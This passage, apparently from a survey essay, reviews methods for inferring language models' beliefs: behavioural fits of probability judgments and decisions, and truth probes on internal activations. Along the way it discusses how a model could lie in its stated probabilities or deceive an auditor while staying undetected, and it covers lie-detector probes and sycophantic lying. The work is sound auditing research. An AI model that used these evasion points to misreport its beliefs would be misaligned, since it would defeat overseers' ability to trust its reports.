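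The researchers estimated α and β for each question on one set of cases and made their predictions on another. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability judgments, and then the judgments from the decisions. They assessed the predictions partly by the concordance index, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three tasks, and z accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. They said yes more often as z rose, but the increase was gradual and noisy, while the most capable models nearly always said no below a threshold and yes above it.

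These results exclude cases where any of a model's 16 answers was unreadable. That removed more than a third of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, so its scores may be slightly too high. Most other models lost few cases.

### Predicting new kinds of decision

In that first test the researchers had already seen how a model handles each kind of question. To make the task harder, they replaced the separate values of α and β with a single pair for all questions, and used the threshold τ that each prompt implies:

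logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

The researchers could now estimate α and β from prompts about thresholds and costs alone, then predict how the model would bet. They could also estimate them from the kidney disease and Werewolf tasks and predict decisions about survey experiments, or change both the task and the type of prompt. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably worse than when the researchers could adjust α and β to each question.

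Smolin and Wilder also compared the full set of answers with a single stated probability. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive gain over guessing. For instance, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86. This is useful to an auditor who can't ask 16 questions about everything, at least where the model has no reason to lie.

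The fitted thresholds were less reassuring for the weaker models, because the z at which they accepted a bet was often higher than the z at which they said yes to an equivalent decision about screening or voting. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds stayed closest to the ones in its instructions and differed little across the three types of prompt.

### Branching from shared reasoning

A model's belief may change as it reasons toward an answer. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder chose 30 cases from each task and two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They asked the model to reason about each case, without requiring a number, until they had five different pieces of reasoning. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 25 answers per case. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation among the answers to a case. If the reasoning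 had made no difference, answers that followed the same piece would have been no more alike than the rest.

In a second experiment, they collected 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each with all 16 prompts. Answers generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. But an observer could usually predict something about an answer even from answers that followed different reasoning, presumably because every conversation starts largely from the same weights.

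Okcu and colleagues found a related effect in models that move around simple grid worlds. When they transplanted the reasoning behind one decision into another and forced the model to act, its action followed the transplanted reasoning. But changes in the beliefs the model reported along the way didn't consistently explain changes in its preferred action. So reasoning can influence a model's choice in ways that its reported beliefs don't fully capture.

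The branching result complicates the main experiment, in which every prompt told the model to reason first. The model reasoned separately before each of its 16 answers about a patient. Goldstein treats each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs. If he is right, z is closer to the shared opinion of 16 similar agents than to the belief of any one of them.

### What the method takes for granted

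Smolin and Wilder don't have to assume that a model's beliefs are true. A model that believes kidney disease mostly affects the young could score perfectly if its answers and choices all followed from that belief. An auditor could then compare z with the patients' actual health and find the mistake. The method therefore doesn't need the part of Davidson's principle of charity that he called correspondence. It also doesn't assume that the model responded sensibly to the evidence.

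The method assumes that a single estimate for each case lies behind all of a model's answers and choices. Some models might instead use one estimate when they answer and another when they choose, in which case two estimates per case should predict their behavior better than one. Smolin and Wilder tested this with all nine models in all three tasks, and the predictions hardly changed. The weaker models' low scores therefore look more like noise than like the result of two stable but different estimates.

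The requirement that β be above zero means that a stronger belief never makes a yes less likely. Without a requirement like this, we couldn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's mirror image, an agent that wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always acts against its own aims. But the requirement can also hide signs of lying from an auditor. A model might report 0.9 for the patients it treats as healthy and 0.1 for the patients it treats as ill. Its behaviour is perfectly regular, and a sensible observer would suspect that it was lying in its reports. But the formula can't represent a yes becoming less likely as the reported belief rises, so using it to predict the model's decisions from its reports would work no better than guessing, and the model would seem to have no belief at all.

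A milder distortion would leave the score almost unchanged. Suppose a model halves every probability it reports. Because the reports set the scale of z, the inferred beliefs would be half as large as the real ones, and a real threshold of 0.33 would appear as 0.17. The predictions would be about as accurate as before. An auditor might notice the odd threshold, but an honest model could have the same one if it regarded a missed case as five times as bad as an unnecessary screening, instead of twice. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that different preferences can rationalise the same choice if the probabilities differ too.

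Fitted thresholds can hide framing effects in the same way. Suppose a model follows the 33.3 percent rule exactly, but accepts the equivalent bet only when z is above 0.6. For a patient with a z of 0.5, it recommends screening and declines the bet. A test that treated the two decisions as equivalent would record an inconsistency for every patient with a z between 0.33 and 0.6. Smolin and Wilder's main test fits a separate threshold to each question, so the model can get a perfect score. They take no position on whether such a model is irrational, since a dislike of risk might explain its caution about betting. They suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities.

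A model can therefore score high in the main test even if it treats equivalent choices differently. The test on new kinds of decision is stricter because it allows no separate threshold for bets. Comparing the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones also directly tests whether the model follows its instructions, although this comparison relies on the model's reports to set the scale.

### When the predictions fail

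If a model's answers don't fit the formula, Smolin and Wilder conclude that it isn't useful to describe the model as having beliefs, rather than that its beliefs are irrational. Wilder defends this approach by imagining a completely disordered agent, whose response to one situation can't be used to predict its response to another. He argues that we couldn't describe such an agent as holding beliefs. He adds that predictability alone isn't enough to justify that description, and he sees no way to do without a normative standard.

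Attributing a belief here thus requires coherence, but only as a matter of degree, since a score can fall anywhere between guessing and perfection. However, very different models can get the same low score. One may have no opinion about whether a patient is ill. Another may be quite sure that the patient is ill but choose between the options almost at random, perhaps because it loses track of which letter stands for which option. The second model has a belief and fails to act on it, which is the sort of irrationality an auditor might be looking for.

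The three probability judgments could help tell these models apart. If a model's number, range and phrase agree from patient to patient, it has some stable opinion, even if its decisions don't reflect it. If these judgments are inconsistent too, there is much less reason to credit the model with a belief. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would miss this difference.

### Could the model be following an obvious feature?

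Suppose a model has no opinion about kidney disease but gives higher numbers and more yeses for older patients. All 16 answers would rise with age, so a single number per patient would predict them well, and the researchers would call that number a belief. In Werewolf, the answers might similarly rise with the number of players who have accused someone.

Successful predictions in new tasks are only a partial answer, because Smolin and Wilder infer z separately from the model's answers in each task, so age could produce it in one task and accusations in another. Still, a model that merely says yes more often to older patients wouldn't adjust its answers properly to the stated standards. To match the results, it would need something that works very much like a probability, because it would have to say yes to a 70-year-old under a 5 percent rule and perhaps no under a 33.3 percent rule, accept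 or decline the equivalent bets, and then do the same with accusations in Werewolf.

An agent may have beliefs about which patients are ill, or it may have preferences that happen to track illness through the patients' features. Yamin and colleagues think that at this point there is no observable difference between the two, because the agent will act the same way in either case. They choose to count as belief whatever part of the decision carries information about illness. This fits how we talk about people. A nurse who judges the risk of kidney disease by age alone still has a belief about that risk, though a crude one.

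But new evidence could separate the two. We could tell the model that a reliable test has just ruled out kidney disease in a 90-year-old patient. A model with a belief about the disease should stop recommending screening, while one that merely follows age will keep recommending it. We could also ask about an illness that mainly affects children, where the answers should fall with age.

A simpler check would be to test whether z predicts the 16 answers better than the patient's age does. Smolin and Wilder report no such comparison. A comparison with all 12 facts in the profile would be less informative, because a sensible belief about the patient has to depend on those facts too.

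The prompts may also have made the task easier. A capable model told to reason first and then to screen if the probability is at least 10 percent will probably write down an estimate and compare it with 10 percent. Its decision is then little more than another report of a probability. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that single decisions about one unknown fact are a very small part of what people use language models for.

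In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models by rewarding them only for good choices. The models' choices improved, but the probabilities they reported didn't improve as much. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned a shortcut from evidence to choice that bypasses belief. An interpretationist could answer that the better choices are evidence of a better belief, which the model hasn't learned to put into words. To decide between these explanations, we could test whether the improvement carries over to new decisions about the same facts, as it should if the belief improved.

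### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Smolin and Wilder use every answer to infer z. Yamin and colleagues instead start with the probability a model states and check whether its decisions reveal anything more. They gave four models four medical problems and asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

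In all 16 combinations of model and problem, the decisions carried some information about which patients were really ill beyond what the stated probability conveyed. Yamin and colleagues measured this by predicting illness from the stated probability alone, and then from the stated probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. For two of these last three models, the estimates are too rough to exclude zero. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check with z in place of the stated probability, and for highly capable models the leftover information was below 5 percent on their measure.

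Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations. Six results were compatible with a weaker form of the requirement, and only one, for Llama on children with fever, clearly violated it. Direct checks of whether probabilities fit together are a separate kind of test, and models that did well on one kind didn't always do well on the other. Passing both of Yamin's tests means only that some nearly rational agent with the stated beliefs would act the same way. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could also pass.

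### Betting against one's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found much larger gaps in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (2025). They asked seven models to estimate the probabilities of events in 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then told each model the market's probability and asked it to bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet on it if the market's probability is 0.454, and against it if the market's probability is 0.7. No model bet in line with its own forecasts more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models, which included GPT-4o, often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

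Pal and colleagues checked that the models knew how to bet by offering them bets on a fair coin toss at the wrong market price. Every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the favourable side. Each model also bet under two different instructions about how to value money, and the directions of its bets under the two instructions had a correlation of around 85 to 90 percent. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently, but not on the beliefs they state.

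A single hidden belief could explain this pattern if it guided both sets of bets and the reports failed to express it. But the betting prompt may also explain why the bets agree. The version that Pal and colleagues print includes an example of a trader whose estimate of the event's probability is higher than the market's and who bets on yes. A model that tended to copy this example would bet in the same direction both times, whatever it believed about the event.

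The models' beliefs may also have changed between the forecast and the bet. In one version of the experiment, they gave the forecast as a single letter without reasoning, while the betting prompt let them reason and told them to form their own estimate. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment suggests that this difference alone could shift a belief considerably. Learning the market price could also shift it, although an estimate that moved only part of the way towards the price would stay on the same side of it.

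Pal and colleagues' models are older than the strongest ones in Smolin and Wilder's experiment, so some of the difference between the two results probably reflects real progress. Some of the difference also comes from how each test defines a mismatch. Suppose a model bets on an event only when its forecast is at least 20 points above the market price, and otherwise bets against it. If the market price is 0.45 and the model's forecast is 0.55, it bets against the event even though its forecast favours betting on it. Pal and colleagues would count this as acting against its belief. Smolin and Wilder's main method would fit a threshold of 0.65 for bets at that price, which would make the model's behaviour entirely predictable.

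### Separating bad beliefs from bad choices

Sun and colleagues state the loss from each mistake, so they don't have to infer preferences. They also use invented data for which they know the correct probability. They can then work out how much of the loss from a decision is due to the reported belief and how much is due to the choice.

Suppose that the penalty is 4 points for missing a disease and 1 point for an unnecessary screening, and the evidence supports a 0.3 probability of disease. The expected penalty is then 0.7 points for screening and 1.2 for not screening. If a model reports a probability of 0.1, the best decision given that report is not to screen, which would add 0.5 points to its expected penalty. If it screens anyway, it avoids those 0.5 points, and its total loss relative to the best decision on the evidence is zero. Someone who checked only the decision would notice nothing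 wrong. Sun and colleagues say that this can happen when a model bases its decision on a different belief from the one it reports.

To test whether the mismatches came from poor choosing, the researchers gave GPT-5.5 the probabilities and asked it only to decide. With medium reasoning, it reliably chose the best action. So when it had estimated the probabilities itself, the mismatches probably arose because it acted on a different estimate from the one it reported. Without reasoning, its choices matched the given probabilities only 87 to 90 percent of the time, so some of its mistakes were failures to act on a known probability.

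The division depends on the model adopting the stated penalties as its own. Sun and colleagues cite other work by Yamin's group in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of adopting the ones a user specified. A model that weighs a missed disease as far worse than a 4-point penalty would seem to choose badly, even if its choices were perfect given its own preferences.

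## Looking for beliefs in a model's internal activations

The methods described so far infer a model's beliefs from what it says or chooses, so they must assume something about how beliefs lead to answers. Representationalists prefer to look inside the model. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, researchers can change any of its activations, see what happens to the output, return the model to its starting state, and try again.

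Researchers who look for beliefs in a model's activations hope to find a representation of truth, an internal mark that separates the sentences the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false and that helps determine what it writes. Suppose a model tells the dispatcher that the Mill Bridge is safe while internally marking that sentence as false. An auditor who could read the mark wouldn't need to guess at a desire that would explain the detours. But the auditor would first have to identify the mark among the model's many internal states, and the usual ways of doing that assume that the model is largely right and consistent.

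### What gives an internal state its content

An activation is just a number, so a theory of content has to explain what makes it about bridges rather than boats. Chalmers finds two main ideas in such theories, information and use. The first idea is that a state represents what it carries information about. For example, some neurons represent edges at a certain angle because they fire when such edges are present. The second is that a state represents whatever it helps the system deal with. If strengthening a pattern of activations makes a model talk about cats, that is some evidence that the pattern represents cats. The information approach works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use approach often leaves several interpretations open, so theories increasingly combine the two.

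A theory based on information also has to explain how a representation can be wrong. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and the right background conditions, it is certain to be so, which means a state can't carry false information. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, Dretske therefore held that a state acquires its content during a learning period. Suppose that by the end of training, a certain state was active only when a text described a sound bridge. If the same state is now active for the cracked Mill Bridge, it wrongly represents the bridge as sound. This requirement is similar to charity but weaker, because a state has to be right while it acquires its content but can be wrong afterwards.

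The best-known example of both ideas is a small language model called Othello-GPT. Its developers trained it on lists of moves from Othello, without giving it the rules or any depiction of the board, and it learned to produce mostly legal moves. They then trained probes, small separate classifiers, to work out from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, so the activations carried information about the board.

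Being able to decode the board from the model's activations doesn't show that the model used that information. The activations might have encoded only the list of moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could have learned the rules of Othello and computed the board from that list. To rule this out, researchers changed the activations so that the probe's output for a square switched from a black piece to a white one. The model then made moves that suited a white piece there, which is evidence that it used the information about the board that the probe had decoded.

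### How a truth probe works

A truth probe applies the same technique to sentences. Researchers feed a model many statements whose truth they already know, and record its activations at the last token of each. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) describe a typical version in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. One of their data sets has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false. They trained a probe on 1,116 of these and tested it on the other 478. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, has 32 layers, and a token's activation at each layer is a list of 4,096 numbers.

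The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 1, and training had given the probe the weights 2 and −1. The total would be

2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2,

which the standard logistic formula converts to a probability of 0.88 that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements count as more probably true the further they lie along it. Researchers call this a truth direction. The probe never sees the sentence itself, so Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim.

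Researchers can then test whether the model uses the direction by altering its activations. In the example, changing the activation from (1.5, 1) to (−0.1, 1.8) moves it backwards along the truth direction and changes the total from 2 to −2, so the probe's probability falls to 0.12. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked real models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true or false, altered the models' activations along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the models became less likely to answer correctly. If a model's performance systematically gets worse, it was probably using that direction to distinguish true statements from false ones.

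### Accuracy and the researcher's answer key

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires that what the representation marks as true should mostly be true, on subjects where we expect the model to be right. Herrmann and Levinstein require this because true beliefs should help explain why language models perform so well. If a model's supposed beliefs were mostly false and this made no difference to its performance, there would be little point in calling them beliefs. They acknowledge that this standard is closely connected to Davidson and Lewis's principle of charity. They would begin with plain, settled facts, just as an interpreter of a foreign language starts with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy.

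Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence, which would be closer to Lewis's version of charity. Developers control what a model reads, so they could deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes's demon, and its false beliefs would then be reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein rejected this option mainly because it is impractical. Checking whether a model knows where Paris is is easier than working out which falsehoods it ought to believe after reading most of the internet.

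In practice, accuracy means agreement with the researcher's labels. Poulis and colleagues define truth this way for their experiments. This causes a problem even when every label is correct, because many other properties coincide with truth on a list of settled facts. The true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe, that scientists accept, and that anyone can verify online. A probe that detected any of these properties would pass the test.

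In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that very accurately classified statements such as "Penguins can fly" as true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, where guessing would get about 50. Training the probes on some other negated sentences didn't solve the problem, which showed that they had detected something other than truth.

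### Coherence and the contrast-consistent method

The second standard, coherence, requires a representation to treat related sentences consistently. If it gives a high probability to "Paris is in France", it should give a low one to "Paris is not in France". It should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and this consistency should extend to sentences joined by "and". Herrmann and Levinstein again connect their standard to charity. They note that for Davidson and Lewis nothing counts as a set of beliefs unless it largely coheres, and they say their own standard plays a similar role.

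Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a model's knowledge using coherence alone, without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The probe gives each text a probability of being true, which we can call p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to make the following total as small as possible over many questions:

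[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]².

The first term is the consistency loss. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe rules out one of the answers completely. Some examples show why the method needs both:

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
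| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training uses both losses because a probe could perfectly satisfy the consistency loss alone by giving 0.5 to everything, or the confidence loss alone by calling every answer false. Before training, Burns and colleagues also subtract the average activation of the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.

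Averaged over ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for probes trained on the correct answers. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by first showing them a series of wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the accuracy of the probe reading its activations rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. This was early evidence that a model's activations can contain the right answer when its output is wrong.

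The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction represents truth, because swapping every p(yes) with its p(no) leaves the loss unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar mirror image, in which a man who visits the dentist wants rotten teeth. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the better result, which still required the correct answers. They say conjunctions could in principle identify the true end without labels, presumably because "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, whereas one false part is enough to make it false.

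### Other things that are consistent

Burns and colleagues thought that few features of a model other than its knowledge would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Take a feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the word "banana". Let p(yes) be h and p(no) be 1 − h. The consistency loss is then

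[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

and the confidence loss is zero too, because either h or 1 − h is always 0. A probe for bananas therefore scores as well as a perfect probe for knowledge.

The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will find them. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. The probes were supposed to learn whether each review was positive, but on average they did no better than chance. In many training runs, the contrast-consistent probe instead learned to perfectly distinguish the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

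They then inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. That result is a little less damaging, because the prompt also said that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, which could give a model a reason to agree with her. But in another experiment, the prompt described Alice's outlook only in general terms, and almost half the contrast-consistent probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

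The Alice experiments matter more for auditing than the banana experiments. The opinions of Alice, or of any other character the model can simulate, may be as consistent as the model's own, so we can't use coherence to determine whose beliefs a probe has found. Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to persist in more sophisticated methods that work without labels.

### Where truth probes stand now

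Herrmann and Levinstein's third standard, uniformity, requires a representation to work the same way across subjects. If the same direction marks truth for statements about cities and about sums, we can hope to use it on subjects where nobody knows the answers. They see this as a practical requirement, since a model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, but we would not know where to look for them.

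Recent work supports a limited kind of uniformity. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained only on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on "The city of Paris is not in Australia". At one later layer, a probe trained on one-step sums ranked a randomly chosen true statement about cities above a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time. The activations for correct sums and true statements about cities seem to have something in common. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes transferred well across simple logical changes to a sentence, and less well to difficult question-answering tests.

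Probes did much worse when checking a statement required several steps, as with "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, hardly better than guessing, although a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The results were similar for sums of two or three operations. This may be because the model hasn't worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. A person who reads "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" may have no belief about it either until they do the sum.

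The truth direction can also change with the wording around a statement. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before the statements about cities, the direction in many layers was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. The models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tries to reconcile the successes with the failures by proposing that a model has many truth directions, some of which work for almost every subject and others for only one. Probes trained on one kind of statement did badly on certain kinds of lying, such as telling users what they want to hear, but probes trained on all the kinds together did well. The specialised directions had more influence on the model's output than the general ones. This is awkward for Herrmann and Levinstein, whose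 standards include both uniformity and use, because the most uniform directions are not the ones the model uses most.

Use is also the hardest standard to test. If researchers change a model's representation of the word "people" from plural to singular, they can expect the model to be more likely to continue with "is" than with "are". But to predict the effect of changing a belief, they also need to know what the model is trying to do. A truthful model and a deceptive one both do better with true beliefs, though they use those beliefs quite differently.

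Probes also still fail to separate truth from properties that usually accompany it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built tests in which the true answer lacks such a property and a false answer has it. In one, the model has to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears as "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and a wrong answer appears as "[11]", which follows it. A probe that actually detects whether the model is following instructions will score the wrong answer higher. All eight of the earlier probes they examined failed at least one of their three tests. A new probe, trained partly on answers that conflicted with instructions, passed all three.

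### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

A probe can also help measure how a model's beliefs bear on one another. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) begins with a model that is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile, but testing each belief separately would not reveal the difference.

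Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. For the third class, they trained it on invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which a model can't have learned anything about. They count a statement as believed if "true" is the most probable class, and as not disbelieved if the most probable class is "true" or "neither". They then take a believed statement P, combine it with each statement x that the model doesn't disbelieve, and apply a second probe to the sentence "Given x, P". The stability of P is the share of these combinations in which the probability of "true" stays above a threshold. If the model doesn't disbelieve 1,000 other statements and the probability stays above the threshold for 880 of them, the stability of P is 0.88.

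That was roughly the average for statements about the locations of cities, across twelve models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. The average was 0.71 for statements about what medicines treat and 0.74 for statements about the meanings of words. Confidence in a statement accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so the two measures are related but distinct.

Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" were coherent, meaning that they could all be right together. At most 0.21 percent of the combinations were exactly coherent in any model and subject, but most were close. In the typical model, making them coherent took an adjustment of about 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for words. These models would have failed a strict test of coherence almost everywhere, but by a graded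 measure they were only slightly incoherent.

The measure depends on an unusual logic of conditionals, in which "Given x, P" is neither true nor false if x is false. Suppose the probe gives x a 0.3 probability of being false. The probabilities are then coherent only if "Given x, P" has at most a 0.7 probability of being true, even if x has nothing to do with P. Some of the apparent fragility in P may therefore be doubt about x. Dies and colleagues also estimated the conditional probabilities a second way, which gave quite different absolute scores but a similar ranking of beliefs, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

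To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the study paired beliefs that the model held with similar confidence but different stability, and had a simulated user challenge each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's answers about the less stable beliefs moved more on average. But the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in only 12 of the 36, and in one of those 12 the answers about the more stable beliefs moved more. The main analysis also left out every pair in which the model's first answer disagreed with the probe. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of stability, but those cases would most interest an auditor looking for lies.

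### Could a probe find a false or incoherent belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe can reveal a model's false beliefs even if researchers selected it for agreeing with their answer key. Researchers start with settled facts, and once a method reliably identifies true beliefs, they can extend it to find systematically false ones. Similarly, we can check a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trust it in a bath whose temperature we don't know.

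This is a good reply when a model's mistakes are few and local. Suppose a probe trained on statements about cities and sums gives a high probability to "bats are blind". Suppose also that the model repeats the claim however we ask, and that altering the activation changes what it says about how bats hunt. It would be unreasonable to deny that the model believes bats are blind. Chalmers also thinks that when a model stably gives a wrong answer, this suggests a false belief.

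The reply is weaker when the mistakes are widespread. Suppose a model's training data has taught it the contents of medical textbooks but also led it to believe that they are often wrong. It rejects the textbook view for 30 of 100 drugs, and the textbook is right each time. One direction in the model's activations marks what it takes to be true, and agrees with the researchers' labels 70 percent of the time. A second direction, which marks the textbook view, agrees with them 100 percent of the time. A probe trained on these drugs will find the second direction, and the auditor will conclude that the model's medical beliefs are very accurate. Training the probe on cities and sums wouldn't help much, because the model agrees with the textbooks on those subjects. Both directions would fit the labels equally well, and which one the probe found would be a matter of luck.

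An auditor can compare the two directions by intervening on them, without assuming that the model is right. If altering the textbook direction leaves the model's prescriptions unchanged, but altering the other direction changes them, the second is the better candidate for belief. The auditor still has to assume something about the model's aims, such as that it is trying to help its patients.

Researchers sometimes exclude false beliefs from their tests. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. That definition allows for false beliefs, but they discard every question the assistant answers wrongly. This makes sense for their purpose, since they want to test whether probes can recover knowledge that the model has but contradicts while playing a role. But their tests don't show how a probe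 would handle a sincere mistake.

Whether a probe can detect incoherent beliefs depends largely on how researchers train it. The contrast-consistent method is unsuitable because it trains the probe to give consistent answers. A model that gives 0.7 to "yes" and 0.5 to "no" is incoherent, but a probe that reported these probabilities accurately would have a loss of 0.29, and training would push it towards a more consistent feature, which might have nothing to do with truth. A probe trained to classify separate statements as true or false doesn't have this problem. An auditor can train it on settled facts and then test whether the statements it marks as true on other subjects are consistent with each other, much as Dies and colleagues did.

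Even then, researchers can rely on charity when they interpret the results. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues' probe for statements about cities classed both "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia" as false. They concluded that the probe was partly detecting whether a sentence contained "not" in those layers, rather than that the model believed a contradiction, and that the middle layers were a better place to look. They had independent evidence for this, because in the early layers a direction that depends on negation accounted for far more of the differences between true and false statements than a general truth direction did. Without such evidence, choosing whichever layer gives consistent results would be like rejecting every translation on which a speaker contradicts herself.

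### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a representation could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards and be an acceptance rather than a belief. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting something means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it.

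Suppose the city's freight manager is almost certain that the Mill Bridge is sound. On a day when one of the lorries is carrying explosives, she plans every route as though the bridge were unsafe. She is still almost certain that it is sound, but she accepts that it is unsafe for that day's planning. The next day the lorries carry gravel, and she sends them across the bridge.

Acceptances guide action, have to be fairly consistent with one another, and can concern any subject. Friedman and Duede say that philosophers distinguish them from beliefs because beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances change with what is at stake. A probe that shows only whether a model marks a sentence as true can't reveal this difference. They add that designing data that could reveal it would be a research project in itself.

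An auditor might not care about the difference. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a definition by Francis Ward and colleagues on which an agent accepts a proposition if it acts as though it were certain the proposition is true. They use acceptance in place of belief because researchers can test for it by changing what the agent observes and checking whether its behaviour changes. Knowing what an agent accepts may be enough to predict where the next lorry will go, but it isn't enough to decide whether someone has lied. The freight manager can believe the bridge is sound and still route explosives around it, so she isn't lying when she says it is sound.

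A better reply is that the objection applies to a single reading, not to probes in general. We could read the model's representation of "the Mill Bridge is safe" once when the lorries carry gravel and once when they carry explosives, with the same evidence about the bridge. The representation behaves like a belief if the routes change and the reading doesn't, and more like an acceptance if the reading changes with the cargo. We could then keep the cargo the same and add an engineer's report of a crack, which should change the reading if the representation is a belief. Dies and colleagues have already measured how a model's representation of a claim holds up when they combine it with many other claims, though they varied what else the model took to be true, not the stakes.

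Friedman and Duede could welcome such an experiment, since they don't reject probes. They think researchers should first study behaviour in many different situations to learn what to look for inside the model. The experiment needs the probe because we would otherwise see only that the routes changed, and we couldn't tell what the probe had found unless we had changed the cargo.

The experiment also presupposes a norm of rationality, since it counts a state as a belief only if the state responds to evidence. If a model continued to mark the bridge as safe after ten engineers had reported cracks, then by this test it would accept that the bridge was safe but not believe it. An auditor could therefore never report that a model had a dogmatic belief. The auditor could instead require the representation to respond to evidence on most subjects, and then treat its failure to do so for the bridge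 as a fault in the model's reasoning.

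## Beliefs as patterns of behaviour that may be partial or divided

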